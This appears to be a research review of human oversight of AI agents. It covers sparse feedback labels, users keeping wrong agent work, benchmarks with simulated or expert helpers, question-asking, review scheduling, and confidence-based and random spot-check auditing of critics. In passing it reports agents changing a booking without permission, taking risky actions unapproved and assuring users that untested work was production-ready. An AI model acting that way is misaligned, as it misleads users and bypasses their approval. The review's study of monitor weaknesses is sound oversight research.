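### What counts as sparse

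| System | Human feedback | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands critic | 4,266 survival labels in training, on 2.8% of segments | 15.9 points on 148 SWE-bench tasks |
| CommentNEPA | No expert ratings in the evaluation | None attributable to human feedback |
| AutoLibra, puzzle game | 18 comments per round | 19.4 points |
| AutoLibra, websites | 18 comments per round | 4.9 points |

OpenHands has many labels, even though they cover only a small share of its log, because the log is very large. At the same rate, a company whose agents completed 1,000 segments a month would collect about 28 survival labels a month and need more than 12 years to match the training set. It could use OpenHands' published critic instead, but that critic was trained on what other companies' users accepted.

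AutoLibra uses little feedback, about 54 comments over three rounds. So few are enough because each comment names a behaviour and a capable language model can already interpret it. A survival label only indicates that something went well or badly, so a critic needs many labels to learn what that was.

### Whether users keep only correct work

A more basic weakness of all these labels is that people can be satisfied with wrong work. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines an invisible failure as one that the user doesn't catch or react to, and notes that the user may even thank the AI.

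Users who rate an agent's work as soon as it stops are mostly rating its summary. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from the OpenHands platform, where the rating request appears as soon as the agent stops. In one example, the request is just below the agent's assurance that it has thoroughly tested a login system and that the system is ready for production. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, which left 1,747 rated records from more than 36,000 sessions, with an average rating of 4.07 out of 5.

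A merge requires a more deliberate decision, but *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests receive no recorded human review. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a code-quality checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that a merge isn't a reliable sign of quality. The tests merged with a fix may not show whether it works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studies agents' fixes for slow code and reports that, for most fixes, these tests also pass on the unfixed code.

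The lack of a merge is also a noisy label for bad code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that, among closed but unmerged fixes, 22.1% were closed because another pull request had solved the problem and 9.2% because of inactivity. Maintainers also reject working code over its style, as they did in METR's study.

Code survival avoids some of these problems, since a user who deletes half of the agent's lines has at least looked at them. But code can also survive because nobody reviewed it. In *SWE-chat*, a study of real coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users committed 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, and 55.9% when they shared the writing. Yet the code that agents wrote nearly alone introduced about three times as many security warnings (0.47 per 1,000 lines, compared with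 0.15). The warnings came from an automatic scanner and the projects differed, so the comparison is rough. Baumann and colleagues suggest that less scrutiny may be one reason more code survived where it was apparently less safe.

Wang and colleagues' data give similar cause for caution. On SWE-bench, the success rate was 21 percentage points lower for attempts with too little testing than for others. In real sessions, the difference was one point and could be due to chance. Perhaps users tested the code themselves, or kept faulty code because nobody had tested it. The success rate in real sessions was even five points higher when the agent had taken risky actions without permission.

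How much harm this does depends on which errors users miss. Suppose they keep 90% of correct work and 50% of wrong work, whatever the error. If an output has a probability *p* of being correct, the chance that the user keeps it is

0.9 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.4 × *p*.

A critic that learned this perfectly would still rank outputs in the right order, so it could choose the best of eight attempts. But it would never score an output below 0.5, so a system that accepted everything above 0.5 would accept nearly all the wrong work. Someone would have to set a new threshold using labels of actual correctness.

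The ranking itself fails if users miss some errors more often than others. They are likely to notice a page that doesn't load, but may never notice that a filter for "trial" accounts matched nothing. A critic trained on their behaviour would learn to score errors like the broken filter almost as highly as correct work, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix that. The 24 features help little, because o3 can mark a fault only if it finds evidence in the session, and such an error may leave no evidence that o3 recognises.

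Adding users' outcomes to the training data made the critic better at choosing patches that pass hidden tests, so those outcomes carry some information about correctness. Waiting longer before assigning a label might add more. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, half of the fixes made within 30 days of a merge came in the first week, so a label assigned after a month would reflect some errors that a label assigned at the merge would not.

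How long code survives after a merge is hard to interpret, however. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 merged lines and compared agents' code with people's. When the analyses treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 found that developers changed code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, sooner than code from people. Only three found this when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

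## Agents tested with different amounts of human participation

People decide whether to merge or keep an agent's code only after it is written, too late to help with the task that produced it. A person can also help while the agent is still working, by answering questions, commenting on a draft or taking over for a few steps. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested agents with and without this help, which often raised success a great deal. But in some of them a language model played the person, and much of the help consisted of supplying information the agent lacked or doing part of its work, so the gains are a poor measure of how well people correct a critic.

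### Six kinds of task, alone and with help

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, with 397 tasks in six domains: customer service for a shop, a telephone company and an airline, plus coding, research proposals and bargaining. The researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and added people who know, want or must approve something. The agents ran on five models, all now old: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

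The benchmark defines five levels of participation:

- Full automation: the agent works alone.
- Minimal input: a person confirms a few key steps.
- Equal partnership: the agent and the person go back and forth.
- Agent-assisted: the person leads and the agent helps.
- Human-driven: the person stays in charge throughout, with the agent on call.

The team tested only the full automation, equal partnership and agent-assisted levels. The person can clarify by supplying missing information, give feedback on something the agent has already produced, or exercise control by approving, blocking or taking over an action.

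In one airline task, a customer wanted to move a booking to the cheapest flight on the following day. Working alone, the agent kept the original business cabin and changed the booking without permission. When working as an equal partner with a human, it asked for the missing details, learned that the customer wanted economy, and got approval before making the change.

On average, equal partnership raised the share of tasks completed by 8.4 percentage points over full automation, and the task score, which gives partial credit, by 11.5 points. The benefit varied a lot between models. The share of tasks completed rose by 16.9 points with GPT-4.1, about 9 with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 2.5 with DeepSeek-V3, while Llama-3.1-8B did very slightly worse than it had alone.

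GPT-4.1's results on the 30 research tasks showed both the highest recovery rate and the largest rise in task score, 36.7 points. It completed four of these tasks alone and 20 with help, recovering 17 of its 26 failures (65.4%) but failing one task it had previously completed.

The recovery rate does not count losses of that kind, which can be large. DeepSeek-V3 recovered 25% of the research tasks it had failed alone, but its overall completion rate was 20% both with and without help. Since there were 30 tasks, it must have recovered six and failed all six that it had completed alone. On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 recovered two failures but lost four of its five successes.

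Some of these reversals, in both directions, are probably luck, because each model made only one attempt at each task. The team used settings that reduce random variation, but didn't repeat the full-automation runs to see how many failed tasks would succeed on a second attempt without any help.

Help also didn't raise completion rates when the agent didn't or couldn't use it. Claude Sonnet 4 completed none of the research tasks, with or without the simulated person. It delivered a proposal on 87% of them, but the simulated person contributed only 11% of the steps, the lowest share in the study. On coding tasks, Llama-3.1-8B completed under 2% even though the simulated person contributed 41% of the steps, the same completion rate as when it worked alone.

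### Help that arrives without a question

At the equal-partnership level, the simulated person mostly waited for the agent to ask. At the agent-assisted level, the person also sent one message with relevant information at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had asked. The team compared all three levels using GPT-4.1 on coding and research tasks.

On coding, GPT-4.1 completed 39.1% of tasks alone, 52.2% in equal partnership and 63.5% with the extra message. On research, it completed 13.3%, 66.7% and 70.0%. The extra message recovered 19 coding tasks and broke six. On research, it recovered eight tasks and broke seven, so the completion rate rose only slightly.

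A language model reviewed the 13 broken tasks and attributed seven to a message that came too early and six to one that was redundant or distracting. It attributed none to an unrelated mistake by the agent, which is hard to believe with only one attempt per task. Still, six of the seven early messages were on research tasks, and early advice could also do more harm than late advice in the experiments with automated critics.

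The team also tested GPT-4.1 with one channel at a time. Clarification worked best when the person had an unstated requirement, recovering 29% of the earlier failures, compared with 17% for feedback. Feedback worked best when the output needed several rounds of checking, recovering 31%, compared with 14% for clarification. When an action needed approval, control prevented unauthorised actions in every task, while clarification and feedback each did so in about half.

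In five of the six kinds of situation the team defined, the best single channel did better than all three together. Some of these differences amount to only a few tasks, but they suggest that adding ways to interact can lower performance.

Of the three channels, feedback on a draft comes closest to correcting a critic's mistake, because the person is judging work that already exists. But the agent often ignored it. A model judge found that GPT-4.1, when working in equal partnership with a person, acted on about 20% of the feedback in coding tasks and 54% in research tasks. The judge checked at most the next five steps, so it would have missed any later response.

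### Simulated people

GPT-4.1 simulated the human participant in these experiments and graded any work the benchmark's programs couldn't check, including work by agents running on GPT-4.1 itself. Human reviewers checked only whether the scenarios made sense, and passed 91% of the 79 they examined.

The gain depended on which model played the person. On a sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 15.0% alone, 26.7% with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user (a gain of 11.7 points), and 40.0% with DeepSeek-V3 in that role (a gain of 25 points). Wu and colleagues call their main results conservative because their usual simulator gave the smallest gain of the four they tried. The results are conservative compared with those from other simulated users, but real people might help less than any of them.

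The simulated person had one of three personalities in each domain. For coding, these were a novice, a senior reviewer and someone in a great hurry. Changing only the personality changed GPT-4.1's success rate by up to 21.8 points on coding and 33.4 on research.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent serving them. The service tasks in HAS-Bench come from τ-bench's successor.

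The simulated customers were more cooperative than people. They gave complete information early and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which made the tasks easier and inflated the agent's success rate. Better general-purpose models weren't reliably better at imitating customers. The human participants were also playing roles from written instructions, so real customers may be even more difficult.

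*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks from τ-bench. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user also changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

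These results leave the size of the HAS-Bench gains uncertain. If simulated users answer questions more fully than real ones would, the benchmark will overstate how much an agent gains by asking.

### Experts who take over and agents that seldom ask

Real experts took part in *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in 13 professional programs such as AutoCAD and Photoshop. The experiment with human help used only one program, the code editor VSCode, and two models, GPT-5 and the weaker Qwen2.5-VL. In one version, an expert watched the agent, took over after a serious mistake, and then handed control back. In the other, the expert stepped in only when the agent asked.

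On mid-level tasks, which require several operations in one program, human takeover raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate from 6.7% to 66.7% and GPT-5's from 26.7% to 73.3%. When the agents got help only if they asked for it, their success rates were just 13.3% and 33.3%. They asked an average of 0.2 to 0.3 times per task, and never on simpler tasks. These success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests there were 15 tasks. If so, being able to ask for help let each model complete only one more task.

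Takeover involved a lot of human help, though. With Qwen2.5-VL, the expert intervened 3.9 times per mid-level task and spent 62 seconds operating the program. Doing a mid-level task entirely by hand takes a person about 83 seconds on average across all 13 programs. On the simplest tasks, both models succeeded every time with takeover, but the expert spent 16 to 21 seconds on tasks that take a person about 15 seconds on average.

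The VSCode tasks may be longer than average, so these comparisons are rough. But the expert probably did much of the work, and the figures leave out the time spent watching.

The experts spent less than three seconds per mid-level task answering requests, for a gain of 6.6 points, whereas they spent 48 to 62 seconds on takeover, for gains of 47 to 60 points. The 6.6-point gain is one extra task per model, which is far too little to show that asking is more efficient. It is still possible that the answers were useful but the agents asked too rarely.

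*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found similar reluctance in newer models. Its benchmark includes 152 interactive tasks in desktop programs, such as editing a video or building a 3D scene. A language model plays the user and sends messages the researchers planned in advance. Depending on the task, it sends a message after a set number of steps, after the agent says it has finished, or when the agent asks a question.

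GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 both did best when the user gave a concrete correction. They did less well when the user interrupted them partway through, and worst when they needed to ask for missing information. In those tasks, an agent that doesn't ask never gets the information and has to guess.

The researchers decided in advance what the user would say, so the good results on corrections only show how well an agent carries out a specific change. The tasks don't test whether a person would notice the error and describe it well.

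GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of the interactive tasks, which involved a simulated user, and 31.6% of DeskCraft's 386 ordinary tasks. The two sets contained different tasks, so comparing these rates can't show whether the simulated user helped or hurt.

### Asking about the right thing

An agent can ask questions and still miss what it needs to know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) created three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one database task was to count "quick pit stops", with no time limit given for "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps.

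When the task included all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39.3%, the best result among four models. On coding tasks, it solved 69.1% with full information and 9.4% when it had to ask, which was again the best result.

The researchers measured recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved, and precision, the share of its questions that addressed a gap. They combined the two into one score:

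Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had 61.2% recall and 54.3% precision, and scored 57.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex had similar precision but resolved only 14% of the gaps.

An agent can't pass a task unless it resolves every gap, so a recall of 61% can still lead to a low success rate. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, and the chances are independent, it will resolve all four in only about 14% of attempts. This helps explain why the success rate fell so far even for the model that asked the best questions.

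Most of the useful questions came up only after the agent had started work, so a single round of questions at the start would have missed most of the gaps. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but couldn't explore the database, its recall dropped from 61% to 11%. When the team trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding well-aimed questions, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks.

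Some models have the opposite problem and ask unnecessary questions. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, gave small models clear requests, such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" when there was only one such draft. Four of the five models they studied in detail asked an unnecessary question on roughly 82% to 93% of these requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on about 36%.

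These rates are weak evidence about agents in general because the researchers selected models that often asked unnecessary questions, and each request involved a choice among just three items. Of the first 11 model families they screened, six were unsuitable because they always asked or never did.

When Qwen2.5-3B was instructed to avoid unnecessary questions, a simulated supervisor had to intervene more often in all three sets of 200 requests. In one set, the number of interventions rose from 67 to 80. In four of the five models, measurements of internal activity indicated that the model had represented the request as clear but asked a question anyway.

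The team then adjusted that activity in Qwen2.5-3B when the model was about to ask an unnecessary question. Errors fell by between 74% and 83%, and the model still asked nearly all the necessary questions. This worked much better than the instruction, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents don't have.

The contrast between the two studies shows that counting questions is a poor way to judge an agent. The agents in HiL-Bench missed most of the gaps in most conditions, yet between 43% and 74% of the questions they asked were irrelevant. The contrast doesn't show that small models ask more than large ones, because the studies used very different models and tasks.

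### Sharing the steps of a task

A person can also work alongside the agent throughout a task. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a browser extension. The agent shows its next step for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can take over at any point and hand control back later.

Three of the researchers tried 27 tasks on shopping, social and technical websites. The agent, GPT-4o, completed 48% of the tasks alone, the researchers completed 89% alone, and the two together completed 95%. When they worked together, the person took an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps, or 15.2%, compared with 9.9 steps when working alone.

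With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 4% for the agent alone to 81% with a person. But the person now took 47% of the steps, and the pair did worse than the person alone.

In the shared mode, GPT-4o took the final step in 52% of the tasks, only slightly more than the 48% it completed when working alone. The person must have finished another 43%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the agent finished 5% and the person 76%. Most of the gain therefore came from tasks that the person finished, although the agent may have done useful work earlier in those tasks.

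The researchers typically intervened when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. A person watching can easily catch such mistakes. The experiment provides less evidence about errors that produce plausible results, which critics tend to accept.

The 15.2% also understates the human effort, because the person had to keep watching while the agent worked. The pair's lead over the person alone, 95% to 89%, is small. It amounts to about five attempts out of 81 if each researcher attempted every task once in each mode. The researchers also knew the system well, so other users might find it harder to decide when to intervene.

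### Why these gains are not corrections of a critic

| Study | Human | Amount of input | Who starts it | Gain in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, equal partnership | Simulated | About a third of steps with GPT-4.1 | Agent | 8.4 points on average over five models |
| Wu and colleagues, agent-assisted | Simulated | One extra message, plus answers | Both | 24.4 points on coding and 56.7 on research, for GPT-4.1 |
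| *ProSoftArena*, takeover on mid-level tasks | Real experts | 48–62 seconds per task | Person | 46.6–60.0 points |
| *ProSoftArena*, requests on mid-level tasks | Real experts | Under 3 seconds per task | Agent | 6.6 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated | Planned messages | Person or agent | No comparison on the same tasks |
| Huq and colleagues, GPT-4o | Three researchers | 15.2% of steps | Person | 47 points |
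| Huq and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Three researchers | 47% of steps | Person | 77 points |

The gains in the table are all relative to the agent working alone. In these experiments, no critic accepted or rejected the work before a person improved it, so the results can't show how many of the agent's failures a critic would have passed, or how many of those a person would have caught. *AutoBenchmark* and *Agent Laboratory* did include critics, but neither measured how often human advice corrected a critic's wrong verdict.

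Much of the gain came from information that only the person had. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when the task description included the missing facts, without anyone judging the agent's work. HAS-Bench also favours human participation by design, because its selection rules exclude scenarios that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically on its own.

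Wu and colleagues left HAS-Bench's customer-service tasks out of their comparison of participation levels because the customer has most of the important information. Other tasks in the benchmark need a person's permission, which an agent working alone can't get, however good its judgement.

In the takeover experiments, the person also did part of the work. If an expert opens the right menu and changes the setting, the task succeeds, but the agent may not have learned to recognise or repair its mistake. The intervention wouldn't help a critic judge the next output either.

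A critic can still make a mistake because it lacks information, as with the trial accounts in the revenue table. The manager could have supplied the missing fact in a few words, but the agent had no obvious reason to ask, because its filter ran without an error.

To measure corrections separately, an experiment would have to give the agent and the critic everything the person knows. The critic would judge the finished work, and the person would then review some of the outputs without seeing the critic's verdicts. Any wrong output that the critic accepted and the person rejected would count as a false acceptance caught by human review.

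## When to use a small number of human reviews

If a person can check a long task only a few times, or read only a few of an agent's outputs, the team needs a way to choose which ones. It can schedule the reviews in advance, let the agent request a limited number, or call the person whenever a critic's confidence is low.

### Placing reviews in a long task

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask where to put *K* reviews in a task with *T* stages. In their model, the agent starts with an incomplete idea of what the person wants and drifts further from that goal with each stage it completes alone. At a review, the person reads and comments on the whole draft so far. The agent then repairs part of the error in the stages since the last review and starts the next stage better informed. Later reviews take more effort because the draft is longer.

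Let *ρ*(*r*) be the expected error in the *r*th stage after a review, and *R*(*d*) the total error in *d* stages of unreviewed work, which is *ρ*(1) + … + *ρ*(*d*). A repair leaves a share *κ* of the error, and a review after stage *s* costs *c*(*s*). The best schedule minimises

*κ* × (sum of *R*(*d*) over the gaps that end in a review) + *R*(stages after the last review) + (sum of *c*(*s*) over the reviews).

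Luo and Ding prove that in the best schedule, each gap that ends in a review is at least as long as the one before it. If a schedule has a gap of three stages followed by a gap of two, both ending in a review, swapping them doesn't change the error, which is a sum over the gaps. The swap moves the review between them one stage earlier, when there is less to read, and leaves the other reviews where they were. The new schedule requires less reading for the same error, so the old one can't have been the best.

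Suppose a task has six stages and two reviews. The error starts at 1 and grows by 1 with each stage, starting again at 1 after a review. Each review halves the errors of the stages since the last one. With reviews after stages 2 and 5, the first two stages have errors of 1 and 2, which the first review halves to a total of 1.5. The next three have errors of 1, 2 and 3, which the second review halves to a total of 3. The last stage has an error of 1, so the total is 5.5. Reviews after stages 3 and 5 give the same total (3 + 1.5 + 1), but the person reads eight stages (3 + 5) instead of seven (2 + 5). The table compares these and other schedules, with reading effort in the same units as the error.

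| Reviews after stages | Remaining error | Stages read | Best when reading one stage costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 5.5 | 7 | less than 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 6.5 | 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 11 | 3 | more than 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 5.5 | 8 | never |
| 3 and 6 | 6 | 9 | never |

Without review, the error would be 21. A single review after stage 4 reduces it to 8, so the second review adds much less than the first.

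The theorem doesn't cover the stretch after the last review. With reviews after stages 2 and 5, the gaps are 2, 3 and 1 stages long. The last gap is short because no later review repairs the work done in it. Luo and Ding suggest ending with a review of the finished work, but in this example that leaves more error than a review after stage 5, which also guides the agent through stage 6. However, the reviewer in the model can't reject the finished work, and being able to reject it is often the purpose of a final review.

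### What the result depends on

The swap argument favors early reviews only because they save reading time. It doesn't depend on the fact that error grows. Later reviews take longer because the person rereads the whole draft each time, although in the model this rereading doesn't improve stages that an earlier review already covered. If the person read only the new part, and reading time was proportional to length, both orders of the gaps would take the same total reading time. Luo and Ding show that if reading took no time, the gaps before the reviews should be nearly equal.

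A better reason to review early would be that early mistakes do more damage. The model rules this out because error in it depends only on the time since the last review. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against that assumption in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point, from 10% to 90% of the way through the expected number of actions. They measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

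On short tasks that used software tools, agents succeeded 78% of the time when they learned a missing goal 10% of the way through. Success fell to 50% when they learned it at the 30% point and 39% at the 70% point, about the same as when they never learned it (40%). Information about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly. On longer software tasks, learning the goal as late as the 90% point still raised success from 46% to 71%.

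In the software tasks, all four kinds of information helped even when supplied 70% or 90% of the way through, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none. The exact percentages are uncertain because the groups are small (18 pairs of task and model for the goals in the short tasks). But the value of an intervention clearly depends on what information the agent is missing and what work it has already done without it.

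*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, reports that earlier human intervention seemed particularly valuable in emotionally charged chats, partly because staff who joined early still thought the chat was recoverable. Other advice has to wait until the agent has produced something to comment on. For example, a person helped AutoBenchmark's agent after it had produced overly easy tasks for five iterations.

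Luo and Ding also assume that every review removes the same share of the error. Real reviewers are less reliable. In METR's study, maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. If reviews in the six-stage example removed only a tenth of the error instead of half, reviewing after stages 2 and 4 would leave the least error. Changing the schedule won't help with errors the reviewer can't see at all.

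### Tests on literature reviews and web pages

Luo and Ding tested five schedules, each with three reviews over ten stages, and a sixth with no reviews. No people took part. In the first experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a literature review for each of 40 conference papers, using only the paper's title and abstract. DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the human reviewer and could read the paper's real literature review. It then scored the results from 1 to 10.

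In the second experiment, the agent built ten web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the reviewer and the judge, and its feedback came from a design document that the agent never saw.

| Reviews after stages | Literature reviews: quality | Literature reviews: tokens read | Web pages: quality | Web pages: stages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
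| 1, 3 and 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Human reviews on any schedule raised the quality of the literature reviews by about one point, while the choice of schedule changed it by at most 0.2, about the size of the standard errors. Timing mattered more for the web pages, but the best schedule (1, 3 and 6) beat the evenly spaced one by only 0.18, with standard errors of about 0.2 on each. It also needed a third less reading.

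These experiments are a weak test of the theorem, because four of the five schedules follow its rule that the gaps between reviews never shrink. Even the "uniform" schedule does, with gaps of 2, 3 and 3. Only the schedule with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 breaks the rule, and it is an extreme case. On the literature reviews, this late schedule matched the best one on quality but needed 60% more reading, as the theory would suggest. On the web pages, it scored higher than the schedule with three reviews at the very start.

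The reviewer could also see the answer, as the simulated people in HAS-Bench often could. Much of the gain probably came from the reviewer giving the agent facts it lacked. One agent that worked without reviews gave a campaign page the wrong title and left out a required news section, and it had no access to either requirement.

### Limiting how often an assistant can ask

An agent can also choose when to ask for help, though agents in several earlier experiments seldom did. Limiting the number of questions might make agents save them for what matters. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of one, two and three questions per conversation. Eight models worked on customer-service and shopping tasks, and GPT-5.5 played a customer who revealed details only when asked.

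| Limit | Questions per session | Task score, out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 35.4 | 0% |
| One | 0.84 | 42.3 | 49% |
| Two | 1.45 | 45.4 | 71% |
| Three | 1.90 | 46.6 | 80% |
| None | 2.84 | 49.4 | 100% |

Limiting agents to one question meant they asked two fewer per session and lowered the score by 7.1 points. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that limits preserved 86–94% of the total score, but agents got most of that score without asking anything, so the last column is more informative. It also shows that the early questions were worth the most. Going from no questions to a limit of one gained about eight points per question asked, while removing a limit of three gained about three points per question.

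The saving is smaller than it looks because the limit counted messages, and agents limited to one were more likely to put several questions in it. The limit also exempted exchanges that company policy required, such as checking a customer's identity, and there were more than three of these per session. Counting all of these requests, a limit of one reduced the number made to the customer by about 28%, from 6.3 to 4.5.

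Results also depended heavily on the task and model. One question kept 93% of the benefit on the shopping tasks, because customers could list several requirements in one reply, but only 20–35% in the other three domains. With no limit on questions, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 per session on telephone-company tasks and gained 31.9 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5.

Zhang and colleagues then had each agent check its proposed questions against a record of what the customer had already said. This removed 20% of the questions a model judge rated least useful but only 5% of those it rated most useful. The average score fell by 0.8 points. Without the record, checking the questions did more harm than good.

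Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask can't make it ask about something it hasn't noticed. On the shopping tasks, customers revealed only 31% of their unstated requirements even when the agent could ask any number of questions.

### Calling a person when the critic is unsure

A critic could fill that gap by flagging work that the agent would not flag itself. The critic gives each output a confidence score, and a person reviews the outputs that score below a threshold. This makes good use of the person's time if the critic's confidence scores tend to be low when it is wrong.

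An automated judge's confidence often doesn't show which of its verdicts need human review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system that accepts a cheap judge's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the rest to a stronger model. When GPT-6 picked the worse of two answers, its confidence was 0.9 or higher in 25–41% of cases, compared with 12–21% for the cheap judge. A person who reviewed only verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would see none of these high-confidence errors.

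False acceptances are especially likely to be missed this way. In the revenue example, the critic had no evidence that the table was the wrong one.

An agent's uncertainty is also a poor guide to when to help it during a task. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) restarted 1,864 agent runs from every step except the last, each time with one of four kinds of automated help. They then compared the agent's uncertainty at each step with how much help at that step improved the result.

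When agents wrote code to operate simulated apps, a classifier using 14 measures of uncertainty distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of up to 0.73. Within a failed run, however, the agent's uncertainty at a step was nearly unrelated to how much it benefited from help at that step. For one kind of help, even the best measure had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit, though the step it ranked first was more likely than a random step to be the best place to help. Asking the agent how confident it was also worked badly, since one of the two agents reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps.

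When Li and colleagues intervened at a random step in runs that would have succeeded without help, the average score fell by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system trained on the measured effects of help raised scores by an average of 7.8 points out of 100, but training it took about 82,000 restarted runs. The help also came from models, so a person's advice might be useful at different steps.

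### Adding random spot checks

To find confident errors, a person has to read some outputs for which the critic's confidence is high. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person reviews every output whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share *γ* of the others. The method aims to let no more than a share *α* of all errors escape review.

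The threshold moves only when a review finds an error. If *π* is the chance that the output had of being reviewed (1 below the threshold and *γ* above it), the threshold changes by

*η* × (1 − *π* − *α*) / *π*,

where *η* sets the size of the steps. With *α* = 10% and *γ* = 5%, an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.1*η*, while one found by a spot check raises it by 17*η*. The second change is so large because each confident error found in a 5% sample represents about 20 such errors, most of which nobody saw.

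Without spot checks, the person would find errors only in outputs that the critic already doubted, and each error found would lower the threshold. The person would review fewer and fewer outputs, while errors in the outputs that the critic was confident about went through.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape differs from *α* by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*n*, where *n* is the expected number of errors. This bound holds no matter how bad the confidence scores are. But with *η* and *γ* both at 0.05, the bound is 40/*n*, so *n* must be at least 400 to guarantee that the share is within ten percentage points of *α*. The method therefore suits a long stream of decisions better than a project with a handful of reviews.

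In one test, GPT-5.4 judged the safety of 7,040 chatbot responses that people had already labelled, and the share of errors that escaped stayed close to the target. The method also needed fewer reviews than purely random checking, which has to cover 90% of outputs to let only 10% of errors through. However, the test treated the existing labels as always right, so it gives no evidence about whether a person who spot-checks a plausible output will notice the error.

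When there are few reviews, random spot checks are better at revealing a problem than at correcting it. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a week. The critic is unsure about 100 of them, and 60 of those are wrong. It is confident about the other 900, but 30 of those are also wrong, which is a third of all the errors. A person who reads the 100 doubtful outputs finds 60 errors, while 100 outputs chosen at random from the whole batch would contain about nine.

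If the person moves 20 of the 100 reviews to the confident outputs, they miss about 12 errors they would otherwise have corrected and find, on average, less than one error among the confident outputs. They have about a 50% chance of finding at least one such error that week, and about 93% over four weeks. The person can learn that these errors exist only by reviewing confident outputs.

Any estimate of accuracy should also treat the two samples separately. In the example, 60% of the doubtful outputs are wrong, compared with 9% of all outputs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about estimates that draw mostly on low-confidence outputs and recommends weighting each group by its size.

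Within a single output, a reviewer may do better than chance at choosing what to check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts with one planted error each. When it could look up only one line in the source, it chose the faulty line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. With three lookups it caught 48% of the errors, and with nine it caught them all.

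The same reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft when its prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%. It still corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so the harm came from checking less. People may also check less when they see a high confidence score from a critic, so hiding the score from whoever does the spot checks would be sensible.
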